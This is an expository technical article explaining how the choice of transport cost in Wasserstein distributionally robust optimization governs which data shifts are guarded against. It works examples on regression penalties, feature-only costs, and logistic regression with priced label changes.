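# How the transport cost determines which distribution shifts Wasserstein robustness covers

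## What a transport cost is and how it limits the shifts considered

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization is a method for training a predictive model, or making other decisions under uncertainty, when future data may differ from the data at hand. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training records, where the loss measures how bad a prediction is. The robust method considers a set of distributions near the training data and picks the model whose worst average loss over that set is lowest. A function called the transport cost determines which distributions are in the set. It assigns a number to turning one record into another, and a distribution is in the set if the training data can be turned into it at an average cost no greater than a fixed limit.

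Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea of optimizing against the worst distribution to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass at the lowest total cost, began in 1781 with Gaspard Monge, who studied how to carry material from a mine to building sites. Georg Pflug and David Wozabal combined the two ideas in 2007 to choose investment portfolios.

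Another common way to define a neighbourhood around a dataset uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome. Chen and Paschalidis (2020) point out in *Distributionally Robust Learning* that distributions in such a neighbourhood can only reweight the training records, not add new ones. Distributions in a transport neighbourhood can include new records, so whoever defines the neighbourhood has to decide which new records count as near.

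### Kinds of shift

A record is z = (x, y), where x is the features (the model's inputs) and y is the outcome or label the model predicts. Three kinds of change between training and use have standard names.

*Covariate shift* means that the distribution of the features changes while the distribution of the outcome given the features stays the same. For example, a hospital fits a heart-attack model to patients aged 40 to 60 and later applies it to patients over 70. The ages differ, but a person of a given age and blood pressure has the same risk of a heart attack as before.

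*Label shift* means the proportions of the labels change while the distribution of the features given the label stays the same. For example, a larger share of a clinic's patients have flu in January than in October, but flu causes the same fevers and coughs in both months.

In a *change in outcome given features*, also called a Y|X shift, the same features become associated with a different outcome. For example, an 80-square-metre flat sells for a third more after a metro station opens nearby, so the model, which uses only size and street, now underprices it.

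Real changes rarely involve only one kind of shift, and the kinds overlap even in theory. Suppose that 90% of people with flu have a fever and 10% of people without flu do. If 10% of visitors have flu, a feverish visitor has it with probability 0.5. If half of the visitors have flu, that probability rises to 0.9, so label shift has also changed the probability of the outcome given the features. Similarly, the hospital's older patients will have more heart attacks, so its covariate shift also changes the label proportions.

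A transport cost only assigns a value to each move of a single record, and it includes none of these names. Whether a given shift is covered has to be worked out from those values, and the answer is sometimes surprising.

### Transport cost, budget and ambiguity set

A transport cost is a function c(z, z') that assigns a nonnegative number to moving one unit of probability from data point z to data point z', with c(z, z) = 0. Most transport costs are based on a distance between data points, called the ground metric, and many use the square of that distance.

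Turning one distribution into another takes a plan, which states how much probability goes from each origin to each destination. Kuhn and colleagues compare it to instructions for reshaping one pile of sand into another. Many plans do the job, and the *optimal transport discrepancy* is the total price of the cheapest:

$$\mathrm{OT}_c(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\;\sum_{i,j}\pi(i,j)\,c(z_i,z'_j).$$

Here π(i, j) is the amount of probability moved from point i of P to point j of Q. The amounts moved out of each i must add up to its probability under P, and the amounts moved into each j must add up to its probability under Q.

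Suppose a hospital ward has three records of stays lasting 1, 2 and 6 days, each with probability 1/3. The ward's manager considers a shift to stays of 2, 3 and 6 days, also equally likely. One plan lengthens the first two stays by a day each, and another keeps the 2-day stay and lengthens the 1-day stay to 3 days. If the cost is the distance in days, both plans cost (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2/3. If the cost is the squared distance, the first plan still costs 2/3 but the second costs 4/3, because squaring makes one two-day move cost more than two one-day moves. The other four one-to-one plans change the 6-day stay and cost far more. The discrepancy under squared distance is therefore 2/3. This agrees with Chen and Paschalidis's rule for equally weighted points on a line, which is to sort both lists and match them in order.

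The *budget* δ is the largest average transport cost allowed, and the *ambiguity set* is the set of all distributions whose discrepancy from the training data is at most δ. With squared distance and a budget of 1, the stays of 2, 3 and 6 days belong to the set, while with a budget of 1/2 they do not. (Many papers state the limit as a radius in Wasserstein distance. For squared distance that distance is the square root of the discrepancy, so a radius r corresponds to δ = r². This is why √δ turns up in penalties below.)

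Robust training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q:\;\mathrm{OT}_c(\hat P,Q)\le\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\ell_\theta(z),$$

where P̂ is the distribution of the training records, θ the parameters of the model and ℓ the loss. It is convenient to imagine an adversary who spends the budget on moving data so as to raise the model's loss. What the adversary ends up with is the worst-case distribution.

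### How the adversary spends the budget

The ambiguity set holds infinitely many distributions, and searching it directly looks hopeless. A duality theorem replaces the search by a minimization over a single number λ:

$$\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\ell(z)\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\lambda\delta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sup_{z}\big(\ell(z)-\lambda\,c(z_i,z)\big)\Big\}.$$

The sum runs over the n training records z_i, and "sup" denotes the highest value over all destinations z. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) proves the formula for a class of costs much broader than powers of a distance. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves it assuming little more than measurability.

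In the inner term, the adversary chooses a destination for each record that maximizes the loss there minus λ times the transport cost. Leaving the record in place has no transport cost and gives the present loss ℓ(z_i), so a move is worthwhile only if it raises the loss by more than λ times its transport cost. The number λ converts transport cost into units of loss. Its optimal value is the one at which the worthwhile moves just use up the budget, or zero if the budget is large enough to move every record to the point of highest loss.

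In the ward example, suppose the loss is 1 for a stay of three days or more and 0 for a shorter one, so that the average loss is the share of long stays, which is 1/3 in the records. Under squared distance, the transport cost of turning a 2-day stay into a 3-day stay is 1, and for a 1-day stay it is 4. With a budget of 1, the adversary moves the 2-day record first, which uses 1/3 of the budget because the record carries a third of the probability. Moving all of the 1-day record would take 4/3, and only 2/3 remains, so the adversary moves half of it. The worst-case share is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. The dual formula gives the same figure at λ = 1/4, namely 1/4 + (1 + 3/4 + 0)/3 = 5/6. Blanchet and Murthy describe this pattern in general for worst-case probabilities. Records move into the region whose probability is being maximized if their transport cost is below 1/λ and stay put if it is above,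 and the adversary may have to split those at exactly 1/λ to use exactly the whole budget.

Under plain distance, the two moves have transport costs of 1 and 2. A budget of 1 then covers both moves, and the worst-case share is 100%. Because a budget of 1 allows different shifts under the two costs, comparing 5/6 with 100% gives little indication of which cost is more conservative. However, the ratio between the costs of the two moves is 4 under squared distance and 2 under plain distance, and changing the budget does not remove this difference.

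The formula also shows when a cost is useless. If the loss grows faster than the cost as a record moves far away, the inner term is infinite for every λ, and so is the worst-case loss for any positive budget. This happens when squared prediction error is paired with a plain distance, at least if the adversary can increase the error without limit, because at large distances the squared error grows quadratically and the cost only linearly. Squared error therefore needs a cost that grows at least quadratically.

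Recent work uses the same trade-off to generate data. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) treats the adversary as a map from each training record to its worst-case version, so one can draw samples from the worst-case distribution and look at them. Looking at worst-case records seems a good habit with any method, because it is often the quickest way to check whether a cost makes sense.

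### From prices to a penalty on the model

For small budgets, the dual formula becomes the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on the model, called a *regularizer*. The derivation takes a few lines and shows where the transport cost appears in the result.

Let the cost be a squared norm, c(z, z') = ‖z' − z‖², and suppose the adversary moves record z_i by a small step u. The loss rises by about g_i·u, where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the data (the model's parameters stay fixed). Among all steps of length t, the best one raises the loss by t times the quantity

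$$\|g\|_* = \max\{\,g\cdot u:\ \|u\|\le 1\,\},$$

which is the *dual norm* of g. Applied to the coefficients of a linear model, the dual norm is the largest change in the prediction that a move of length one can cause.

The adversary's net gain on record i is therefore t‖g_i‖_* − λt². It peaks at t = ‖g_i‖_*/(2λ), where it equals ‖g_i‖_*²/(4λ). Putting this into the dual formula and minimizing over λ leaves

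$$\text{worst-case loss}\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i)\;+\;\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\|_*^2}.$$

The worst-case loss is roughly the average loss plus √δ times the root mean square of the dual norm of the loss gradient. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, prove that for sufficiently smooth losses the error of this approximation shrinks faster than √δ as the budget δ goes to zero. For some linear models an exact penalty holds at every budget, as the regression case will show. The derivation also shows that each record moves a distance of √δ times its own gradient norm, divided by the root mean square of the gradient norms over all records, so the adversary moves records farthest where the loss is steepest.

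The regularizer generally measures how fast the loss can rise per unit of transport cost, so its form depends on that cost. If the cost is the unsquared distance, the adversary can do best by concentrating the whole budget on the steepest stretch of the loss, wherever it lies. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) therefore bounds the rise in average loss by the budget times the steepest slope of the loss between any two points. Squaring the distance penalizes long moves heavily and spreads the adversary's effort over many records, so the regularizer uses the root mean square of the slope instead of its maximum.

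For the linear predictor 2x₁ + x₂, suppose only the features can move and the ground metric is Euclidean distance. The step of length one that raises the prediction most points along the coefficient vector (2, 1). It moves x₁ by 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 and x₂ by 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, which raises the prediction by 2(2/√5) + 1/√5 = √5 ≈ 2.24. This increase is the dual norm of the coefficients, and it is also the model's penalty under Euclidean cost. If a loss depends on the features only through the prediction, its gradient with respect to the features is a multiple of the coefficients, so the cost affects the penalty only through this dual norm.

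### Only relative prices matter

Multiplying the transport cost by 4 makes every plan cost four times as much, so a budget four times as large reaches exactly the same distributions. In the two-feature example, a step of length one under the new cost covers half the old distance, so the dual norm halves to √5/2. The square root of the budget doubles, so the product of the two is unchanged. A constant factor in the cost is therefore another way to set the budget and does not affect the kind of shift considered.

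Rescaling features unequally does matter, even when it is only a change of units. Suppose someone records the first feature in units half as large. Its values double and its coefficient drops from 2 to 1, so every prediction stays the same, but the Euclidean penalty is now √2 ≈ 1.41. The same physical change in x₁ covers twice the numerical distance and has four times the transport cost, so the adversary puts relatively more of its shift into x₂. With Euclidean distance on raw data, the shifts the model guards against therefore depend on the units of measurement. Chen and Paschalidis avoid this by assuming standardized features, rescaled to a standard deviation of one, before they discuss how to choose a cost. That is a sensible default, but it assigns the same cost to a change of one standard deviation in every feature, whether or not the features are equally likely to drift.

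The transport cost of a move can also depend on where in the distribution it occurs. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) considers a single outcome y and measures distance after transforming y with an increasing function S. A small move of size h then has a transport cost of about S′(y) times h, which is higher where S is steeper. Errors of the same size can therefore have different transport costs at the centre of the distribution and in its tail.

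The transport cost can encode knowledge about the problem. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that learn by trial and error, gives the example of a navigation task, where the natural distance follows the paths an agent can take. Two rooms separated by a wall are close on the map but may be far apart on foot. Divergences that compare probabilities point by point, such as Kullback–Leibler, have no comparable way to include this knowledge.

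### Free, rationed and excluded moves

A price can be zero, finite or infinite, and the difference between these cases is larger than any difference between two finite prices.

A change with zero transport cost is always allowed. The adversary can make it to every record even with a budget of zero, so the model has to withstand the worst such change across the whole dataset. If a linear model puts any weight on a feature that can change over an unbounded range at zero transport cost, the loss can rise without limit. The penalty is then infinite, and robust training has to set that coefficient to zero.

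When a change has a finite transport cost, the budget limits the share of records the adversary can change. If the change costs at least 10 per unit of probability and the budget is 0.5, that share is at most 0.5/10, or 5%. The budget also limits small changes to a feature, but there the adversary can choose to change many records a little instead of a few records a lot.

If a move has infinite transport cost, the adversary cannot make it under any budget, and a distribution that requires it has infinite discrepancy from the training data. The dual formula must still exclude such moves when λ = 0, the case in which the adversary has more budget than it can use and all finite costs drop out of the formula. Zhang and colleagues ensure this by defining zero times infinity as infinity. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026), which gives the adversary several costs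 with a budget for each, likewise excludes any move that has infinite cost under at least one of them, even if the multiplier on that cost is zero.

Definitions differ on whether a transport cost can be zero between distinct points and whether it can be infinite, so a theorem proved for "any transport cost" may not cover the case at hand. Blanchet and Murthy assume that the cost is finite and is zero only when the point does not move. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) allows zero cost between distinct points but also requires finite costs. It further requires the cost to be convex in the destination, which helps computation. The duality result of Zhang and colleagues covers both zero costs between distinct points and infinite costs.

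The most common infinite cost is the one on changing a label. Gao and colleagues adopt it for classification and justify it for tasks such as image recognition, where the labels in the data are correct. A transport cost that allows changes to the features but not to the label is a *feature-only cost*. Some methods instead give label changes a finite cost. Despite its name, a feature-only cost covers only some covariate shifts. Since no label can change, every distribution in the ambiguity set has exactly the label proportions of the training data. This excludes label shift at any budget. It also excludes the hospital's covariate shift towards older patients if heart attacks are more common among them.

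A change in outcome given features, however, can have a low transport cost. Suppose a healthy patient has a blood marker at level 1 and an ill patient has it at level 2, and we exchange the two levels. Each record moves by one unit, so the average cost under squared distance is 1. The distribution of marker levels is unchanged and half of the patients are still ill, but level 1 now goes with illness and level 2 with health. Under the feature-only cost, a budget of 1 covers this complete reversal, but no budget covers the older patients.

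## Linear regression when only the features may move

For linear regression, a feature-only cost leads to an exact formula for the worst-case error at every budget. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, derived it for a model that predicts the outcome y by β·x, the features x weighted by coefficients β, with the squared error (y − β·x)² as its loss. Their transport cost is

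$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}\|x'-x\|^2 & \text{if } y'=y,\\ \infty & \text{if } y'\neq y.\end{cases}$$

The transport cost for changing the outcome is set to infinity to match existing methods. Treating the outcome as one more coordinate in the distance would penalize the vector (β, −1), whereas common penalized regressions penalize only β. The choice was not based on a judgment that outcomes never change, so there is no particular reason to expect it to describe the shifts a user fears.

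### The worst-case error, step by step

The residual r_i = y_i − β·x_i is the prediction error for record i, and b = ‖β‖_* is the dual norm of the coefficients. RMSE, the usual measure of a regression's error, is the root mean square of the residuals.

Suppose the adversary moves the features of record i by a step of length t. The prediction changes by at most tb, and the adversary picks the direction that enlarges the error, so the squared error becomes (|r_i| + tb)². The step costs t². In the dual formula, the adversary's best result on this record is therefore the highest value over t of

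$$(|r_i|+tb)^2-\lambda t^2 \;=\; r_i^2+2|r_i|\,b\,t-(\lambda-b^2)\,t^2 .$$

If λ is b² or less, this expression grows without limit for any record with a nonzero residual, so λ must exceed b². The expression then peaks at t_i = |r_i|b/(λ − b²), where its value is r_i²λ/(λ − b²). Averaging over the records and adding λδ gives

$$\lambda\delta+\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-b^2}\,\mathrm{RMSE}^2 .$$

The last step is to minimize over λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = b² + b·RMSE/√δ, and with this value the whole expression becomes a perfect square, (RMSE + √δ b)². Hence

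$$\text{worst-case RMSE}\;=\;\mathrm{RMSE}+\sqrt{\delta}\,\|\beta\|_* .$$

The general approximation for a small budget δ gives a worst-case mean squared error of RMSE² + 2√δ b·RMSE. The exact result is larger by δb², which is negligible when δ is small but dominant when δ is large.

### Three distances and three penalties

The formula leaves the distance between feature vectors open. Suppose the length of a move is the largest change in any single feature. The adversary can then change every feature by one unit for the price of changing one. The most harmful move of length one shifts each feature by one unit in the direction of its coefficient's sign, and it raises the prediction by the sum of the absolute coefficients. Robust training then minimizes

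$$\mathrm{RMSE}+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sum_j|\beta_j| ,$$

which is the square-root Lasso, a method that Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang published in 2011. The older Lasso adds the same sum to the mean squared error instead of its root. Both methods set many coefficients to exactly zero, because even a tiny coefficient adds its full absolute value to the penalty, and a weak feature does not improve the fit enough to pay for that. The advantage of the square-root version is that a suitable penalty weight does not depend on how noisy the outcomes are, which the user seldom knows.

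Blanchet and colleagues leave one common distance out of their theorem, the sum of the changes in all features. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, prove the formula for any norm. For the predictor 2x₁ + x₂, the three distances give:

| Length of a move | Most harmful move of length one | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
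| Largest change in any feature | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Euclidean distance | (0.89, 0.45) | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| Sum of the changes | (1, 0) | 2 |

The budget can offset the size of a penalty, so the important difference between the distances is which models they favour. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the readings of two thermometers in the same room. Then 3x₁, 2x₁ + x₂ and 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ all make nearly the same predictions. Under the largest-change distance, all three have a penalty of 3. The adversary can make both thermometers drift together, so the split of weight between them doesn't matter. Under the sum of changes, the penalties are 3, 2 and 1.5, because the adversary does best by making one thermometer drift. This does the least harm to a model that weights both equally. Someone who expects sensors to fail one at a time should probably choose the sum, which rules out the square-root Lasso.

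Rescaling x₁ changed the penalty, and a larger change of units can remove almost all protection against shifts in a feature. Suppose a model predicts apartment prices in thousands of euros, with a coefficient of 4 per square metre and −30 per kilometre from the nearest station. Its penalty under the largest-change distance is 34. If the distance to the station is recorded in metres instead, the coefficient becomes −0.03 and the penalty falls to 4.03, although every prediction is the same. With kilometres, a move of length one covers a kilometre, so training shrinks the station coefficient strongly to guard against errors of that size. With metres, the same move covers only a metre, and the station coefficient is barely penalised.

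Blanchet and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by standardizing the features, but this can also leave a model vulnerable to shifts. If nearly all the training flats lie between 100 and 200 metres from a station, the standard deviation is about 30 metres, and a flat one kilometre away is 28 standard deviations from the average. Standardizing amounts to assuming that a feature that varied little in training will vary little later, which can easily be false in a new neighbourhood.

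### What the worst-case data look like

The derivation also gives the worst-case distribution. The small-budget rule for how far each record moves turns out to be exact here: record i moves a distance of

$$t_i=\sqrt{\delta}\;\frac{|r_i|}{\mathrm{RMSE}} ,$$

and all records move along the same line, the one on which the prediction changes fastest. Records whose outcome is above the prediction move so as to lower the prediction further, and records whose outcome is below it move the opposite way.

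The predictor 2x₁ + x₂ has an RMSE of 5 on four records with residuals 1, −1, 7 and −7. With Euclidean distance and a budget of 1/4, the worst-case shift moves the first two records 0.1 units and the last two 0.7. For the record with residual 7, x₁ falls by 0.63 and x₂ by 0.31, which lowers the prediction by 1.57 and raises the residual to 8.57. Every residual grows by 22% in magnitude, and the RMSE rises to 6.12, which matches the formula's 5 + ½·√5.

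No record splits in this example, unlike the one-day stay on the hospital ward. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) show in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that, for a finite dataset, whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that splits at most one record between two destinations and sends every other record to a single destination.

The worst-case distribution requires the features to drift in step with the residuals, but most causes of drift in real data are unrelated to the residuals. A scale that reads 0.5 units too high moves every record equally, and random measurement noise moves records in ways unrelated to their residuals. If the residuals average zero, either kind of drift, with the same average squared length of 1/4, raises the mean squared error by at most δb² = 1.25, while the worst-case distribution raises it by 12.4. The ratio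 between the two increases grows as the budget shrinks, because for small budgets the worst-case increase is proportional to √δ and the ordinary one to δ. The penalty is therefore far too pessimistic for ordinary drift.

Some shifts resemble the worst case. Suppose renovation raises the price of a flat but the data do not record it. In the training data, owners renovate flats of all sizes, so the effect of renovation ends up in the residual. A few years later, they mostly renovate small flats. Flats that sell for more than the model predicts are now smaller than before, which lowers predictions that were already too low. The same can happen when people react to a model, since loan applicants who know that they are riskier than their file suggests have the most reason to improve the file. Even in these cases, the displacement need not be proportional to the residual or point in the direction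 that harms the model most. The worst case is best treated as an upper limit for shifts in which the relation between an unrecorded cause and the features changes.

### Why the distance is squared

The norm determines the direction in which records move, and the exponent on the distance in the transport cost determines how the adversary divides the budget among them. With an exponent of 1, the adversary can move a thousandth of the data 1000 units on a budget of 1, since 0.001 × 1000 = 1. If the distance is squared, the same move requires a budget of 1000, and a budget of 1 can move that thousandth only about 32 units.

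With squared error the powers below two are ruled out anyway, since the worst-case error is then infinite. For the second power and above, Stefansson and colleagues prove that the worst-case mean squared error is the highest value of

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\,\|\beta\|_*\big)^2$$

that the adversary can reach by dividing an overall allowance among the moves t_i. The power p limits the average of t_i^p. As p grows, long moves become dearer relative to short ones, and the moves even out. In the limit every record may move up to the same fixed distance, and the method coincides with adversarial training, which fits a model to data after perturbing each record as harmfully as a fixed limit allows. In the four-record example, a limit of ½ per record gives a worst-case RMSE of 5.93, compared with 6.12 for the second power. The adversary loses little by spreading the moves evenly, so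 in this case the power matters less than the norm.

If the loss grows only linearly, the transport cost can also use the first power of the distance moved. Quantile regression is an example. For the 90th percentile of an outcome, its loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the prediction and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, let the outcome move as well as the features and find that the robust problem is equivalent to ordinary quantile regression with a dual-norm penalty. With the best intercept, the penalty is the radius (the limit on the Wasserstein distance) times the dual norm, times a constant that depends on the power. For the 90th percentile, the constant is 0.9 for the first power and 0.3 for the second, and it approaches 0.18 as the power goes to infinity.

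When the power is 1, the adversary moves only records above the prediction, where each unit of movement adds 0.9 to the loss. As the power goes to infinity, every record moves equally far. A tenth of them add 0.9 per unit and the other nine tenths add 0.1, so the average loss rises by 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 per unit. If the user adjusts the radius to keep the penalty weight the same, the power affects only the fitted model's intercept, not its slopes.

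### Which shifts the ambiguity set contains

Since no outcome can change, the total cost separates into one transport problem per outcome value:

$$\mathrm{OT}_c(P,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\;\mathrm{OT}\big(P(x\mid y),\,Q(x\mid y)\big)\quad\text{if } P(y)=Q(y)\text{ for every }y,$$

and it is infinite if the proportions of the outcomes differ. The ambiguity set therefore contains the distributions that keep the label proportions of the training data and whose features, within each label, have moved by no more than the budget on average.

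Moving the features while holding the outcome fixed changes the distribution of the outcome given the features, as it did with the blood marker. The ambiguity that Blanchet and colleagues describe as "only with respect to the predictor variables" is therefore different from covariate shift, though a reader could easily confuse the two. If the adversary moves an 80-square-metre flat that sold for 400,000 euros to 75 square metres, the price stays at 400,000, whereas under covariate shift the flat would have the price of a smaller flat.

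Some covariate shifts lie in the set, provided they don't change the distribution of outcomes. Suppose the records include the colour of the front door, which affects neither the price nor anything related to it. If the town repaints its doors, the price given the features stays the same, and the adversary can reproduce the change by altering the colour in each record. But building more large flats would change the distribution of outcomes, so that shift is infinitely far away, like the hospital's shift towards older patients.

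If the outcomes are continuous, the true distribution of the training data is also infinitely far from the sample. A sample of a thousand sales contains at most a thousand different prices, and a continuous distribution assigns probability zero to any finite set of prices, so more data does not help. With a finite number of labels, the distance is infinite whenever the sample proportions differ from the true ones. For example, if the labels are flips of a fair coin, 52 heads in 100 flips is enough.

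A common justification of the method is that if the ambiguity set is large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, the worst-case loss is an upper confidence bound on the true loss. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) presents the bound in this form. It also cites Fournier and Guillin's result that, with N records and n features, the Wasserstein distance between a sample and its true distribution shrinks like N^(−1/(n+1)). With 20 features, halving the distance takes about two million (2²¹) times as much data. Under a feature-only cost, even this slow guarantee is unavailable, because no budget makes the set large enough to contain the true distribution.

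The square-root Lasso avoids this problem. If the cost treats the outcome as one more coordinate under the largest-change distance, another formula of Blanchet and colleagues gives a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute coefficients plus 1. The extra 1 is the same for every model, so it does not affect which model is chosen. The square-root Lasso is therefore also the robust solution for a larger set, in which outcomes can move and which can contain the true distribution. This argument does not work for the Euclidean distance, because the outcome's term is inside the square root with the coefficients.

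### A guarantee about the coefficients

Blanchet and colleagues have a more general reply, which is that the set does not need to contain the true distribution. They ask only that it contain some distribution for which the true coefficients β\* are the best choice. Their method, robust Wasserstein profile inference, measures how far away the nearest such distribution is:

$$R_n(\beta)=\min\big\{\mathrm{OT}_c(P,\hat P):\ \mathbb{E}_P[(y-\beta\cdot x)\,x]=0\big\} .$$

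Under the condition on P, the prediction errors have no linear relation to the features, which makes β the least-squares choice. The simplest case is estimating an average. To turn a sample with an average of 4.8 into a distribution with an average of 5, the plan with the lowest transport cost under squared distance moves every record up by 0.2, at a cost of 0.04. The lowest cost is always the squared gap between the sample average and the candidate value. For the true average, this squared gap shrinks like 1/n, however far the sample as a whole is from the true distribution.

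For regression, the coefficients that are best for at least one distribution in the ambiguity set form a region around the ordinary estimate. The true coefficients belong to it exactly when R_n(β\*) ≤ δ. The method picks the smallest budget at which this happens with a chosen probability, such as 95%, so the region is a confidence region for β\*. The robustly trained coefficients always lie in it too. The resulting budget is proportional to 1/n for any fixed number of features. For the square-root Lasso with d standardized features, normal noise and an error probability α, the rule is

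$$\sqrt{\delta}=\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2d)}{\sqrt n},$$

where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. With 300 features, 10,000 records and α = 0.05, √δ is about 0.104. With 600 features it is only 0.108. The noise level does not appear in the formula.

Blanchet and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data in which three of 300 features matter and the noise has a variance of 100, so no method can expect a mean squared error much below 100 on new data. They repeated each experiment 100 times. With 350 training records, the average test error was 703 for ordinary least squares, 123 for the square-root Lasso with their budget rule, and 117 with the penalty chosen by cross-validation, which tries many values on held-out parts of the data. With 10,000 records, the errors were 108, 106 and 113, respectively. On a diabetes dataset with 64 predictors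 and 142 training patients, the errors were 1.38, 0.60 and 0.57. The budget rule did about as well as cross-validation but needs only one fit.

But the test data in these experiments come from the same source as the training data, so the results are good evidence that the penalty prevents overfitting, but they don't test whether it protects against a shift. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021) report a similar simulation in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, with 1000 datasets of 100 records each. When the two features had a correlation of 0.95 or −0.95, the robust coefficients varied much less from dataset to dataset than the least-squares ones, but were biased towards zero. The paper also proves that if the budget shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the robust coefficients approach the true ones more slowly than the least-squares ones do, and the confidence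 region is too large to be useful.

The reply does not help someone who worries about shifts. With a hundred times as much data, the rule reduces √δ to a tenth, and the model withstands moves a tenth as long. A larger training set does not make the housing market change any less. A budget meant for a real shift has to stay fixed as the data accumulate, and then the confidence region no longer justifies it. The guarantee is a good reason to use the square-root Lasso for estimation, but the case for using it against shifts depends on whether the moves within its budget are plausible.

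### Giving more weight to a distant group

Many real shifts change the shares of groups already in the data. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have features that lie 10 units away from everyone else's, and their share doubles to 20%. A transport plan must move 0.1 of the total probability from the other patients to this group. The transport cost is 0.1 × 10 = 1 under plain distance and 0.1 × 10² = 10 under squared distance. Both figures assume that heart attacks are equally common in the group and among other patients, since the transport cost is otherwise infinite.

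Higher powers make this problem worse. Kuhn and colleagues note that at infinite power, only the longest distance counts, regardless of how much probability travels it. Allowing the group to grow from 10% to 10.1% then requires a limit of 10 units, the same as allowing it to double.

By contrast, doubling the group gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.044 whether the group lies 10 units away or 10,000. That makes divergences convenient for reweighting, but they handle small movements badly. Gao and Kleywegt give the example of a photograph taken with a device that loses contrast, so that dark pixels come out a little lighter and light ones a little darker. They compare pictures by their distributions of grey levels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence places a much too dark version closer to the observed picture than the true one (2.33 against 5.05). The Wasserstein distance ranks them correctly,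 with 84.0 for the dark version and 30.7 for the true picture.

Under squared distance, the budget would have to be 10 to cover the doubling, and a budget that large can make the features useless to the model. Suppose the records within each part of the data have a standard deviation of at most one unit in every direction. The separation between the two parts adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9 to the variance along the line joining them, so the variance of the features is at most 10 in any direction. Take a model with an unpenalized intercept and coefficients β of Euclidean length h. Using the features can lower its RMSE by at most the standard deviation of β·x, which is at most h√10. The penalty at a budget of 10 is exactly h√10, so no coefficients can do better than zero, and robust training can ignore the features and predict the average outcome for every patient. At a budget of 0.01 the model keeps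 its features, but the group can then grow only from 10% to 10.01%.

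## Classification when labels may change at a price

A feature-only cost puts the true distribution infinitely far from almost any labelled sample, as it did for the fair coin that came up heads 52 times in 100. A finite price for changing a label removes this problem. Turning two of the heads into tails corrects the coin sample at an average cost of 0.02κ, where κ is the *label price*. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, trained classifiers with such a price, and *Regularization via Mass Transportation* extended the method to other classifiers and to regression. For labels y of +1 or −1, the cost is

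$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x'-x\|+\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } y'=y,\\ \kappa & \text{if } y'\neq y.\end{cases}$$

The logistic loss grows only linearly, so the distance need not be squared, and the penalty carries δ instead of √δ.

Changing a label costs as much as moving the features a distance of κ. A budget of δ can therefore flip at most a share δ/κ of the labels. With a budget of 0.1, up to 10% of them can flip at κ = 1, and all of them can at κ = 0.1. The definition of κ varies between papers. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) defines the label term as κ|y − y'|, so flipping a label between +1 and −1 costs 2κ.

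### Two terms for each record

Logistic regression turns the score β·x into the probability that the label is +1. The *margin* of record i, m_i = y_i β·x_i, is positive if the model classifies the record correctly and large if it does so confidently. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m_i)). Flipping the label changes the sign of the margin.

In the dual formula, the adversary looks for the best destination for each record, with either the old label or the new one. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, so a move of the features raises the loss by less than ‖β‖_* per unit of distance. If λ is at least ‖β‖_*, no such move pays. If λ is smaller, a long enough move gains without limit. What remains is the choice between leaving the record alone and flipping its label, and the training problem becomes

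$$\min_{\beta,\;\lambda\ge\|\beta\|_*}\;\lambda\delta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\Big\{\log(1+e^{-m_i}),\;\;\log(1+e^{m_i})-\lambda\kappa\Big\}.$$

The first expression in the braces is the loss with the true label, and the other is the loss with the flipped label, less the price of the flip converted into units of loss. As κ goes to infinity, the flipped-label term drops out, the best λ is the smallest one allowed, and the problem reduces to

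$$\min_\beta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log(1+e^{-m_i})+\delta\|\beta\|_* ,$$

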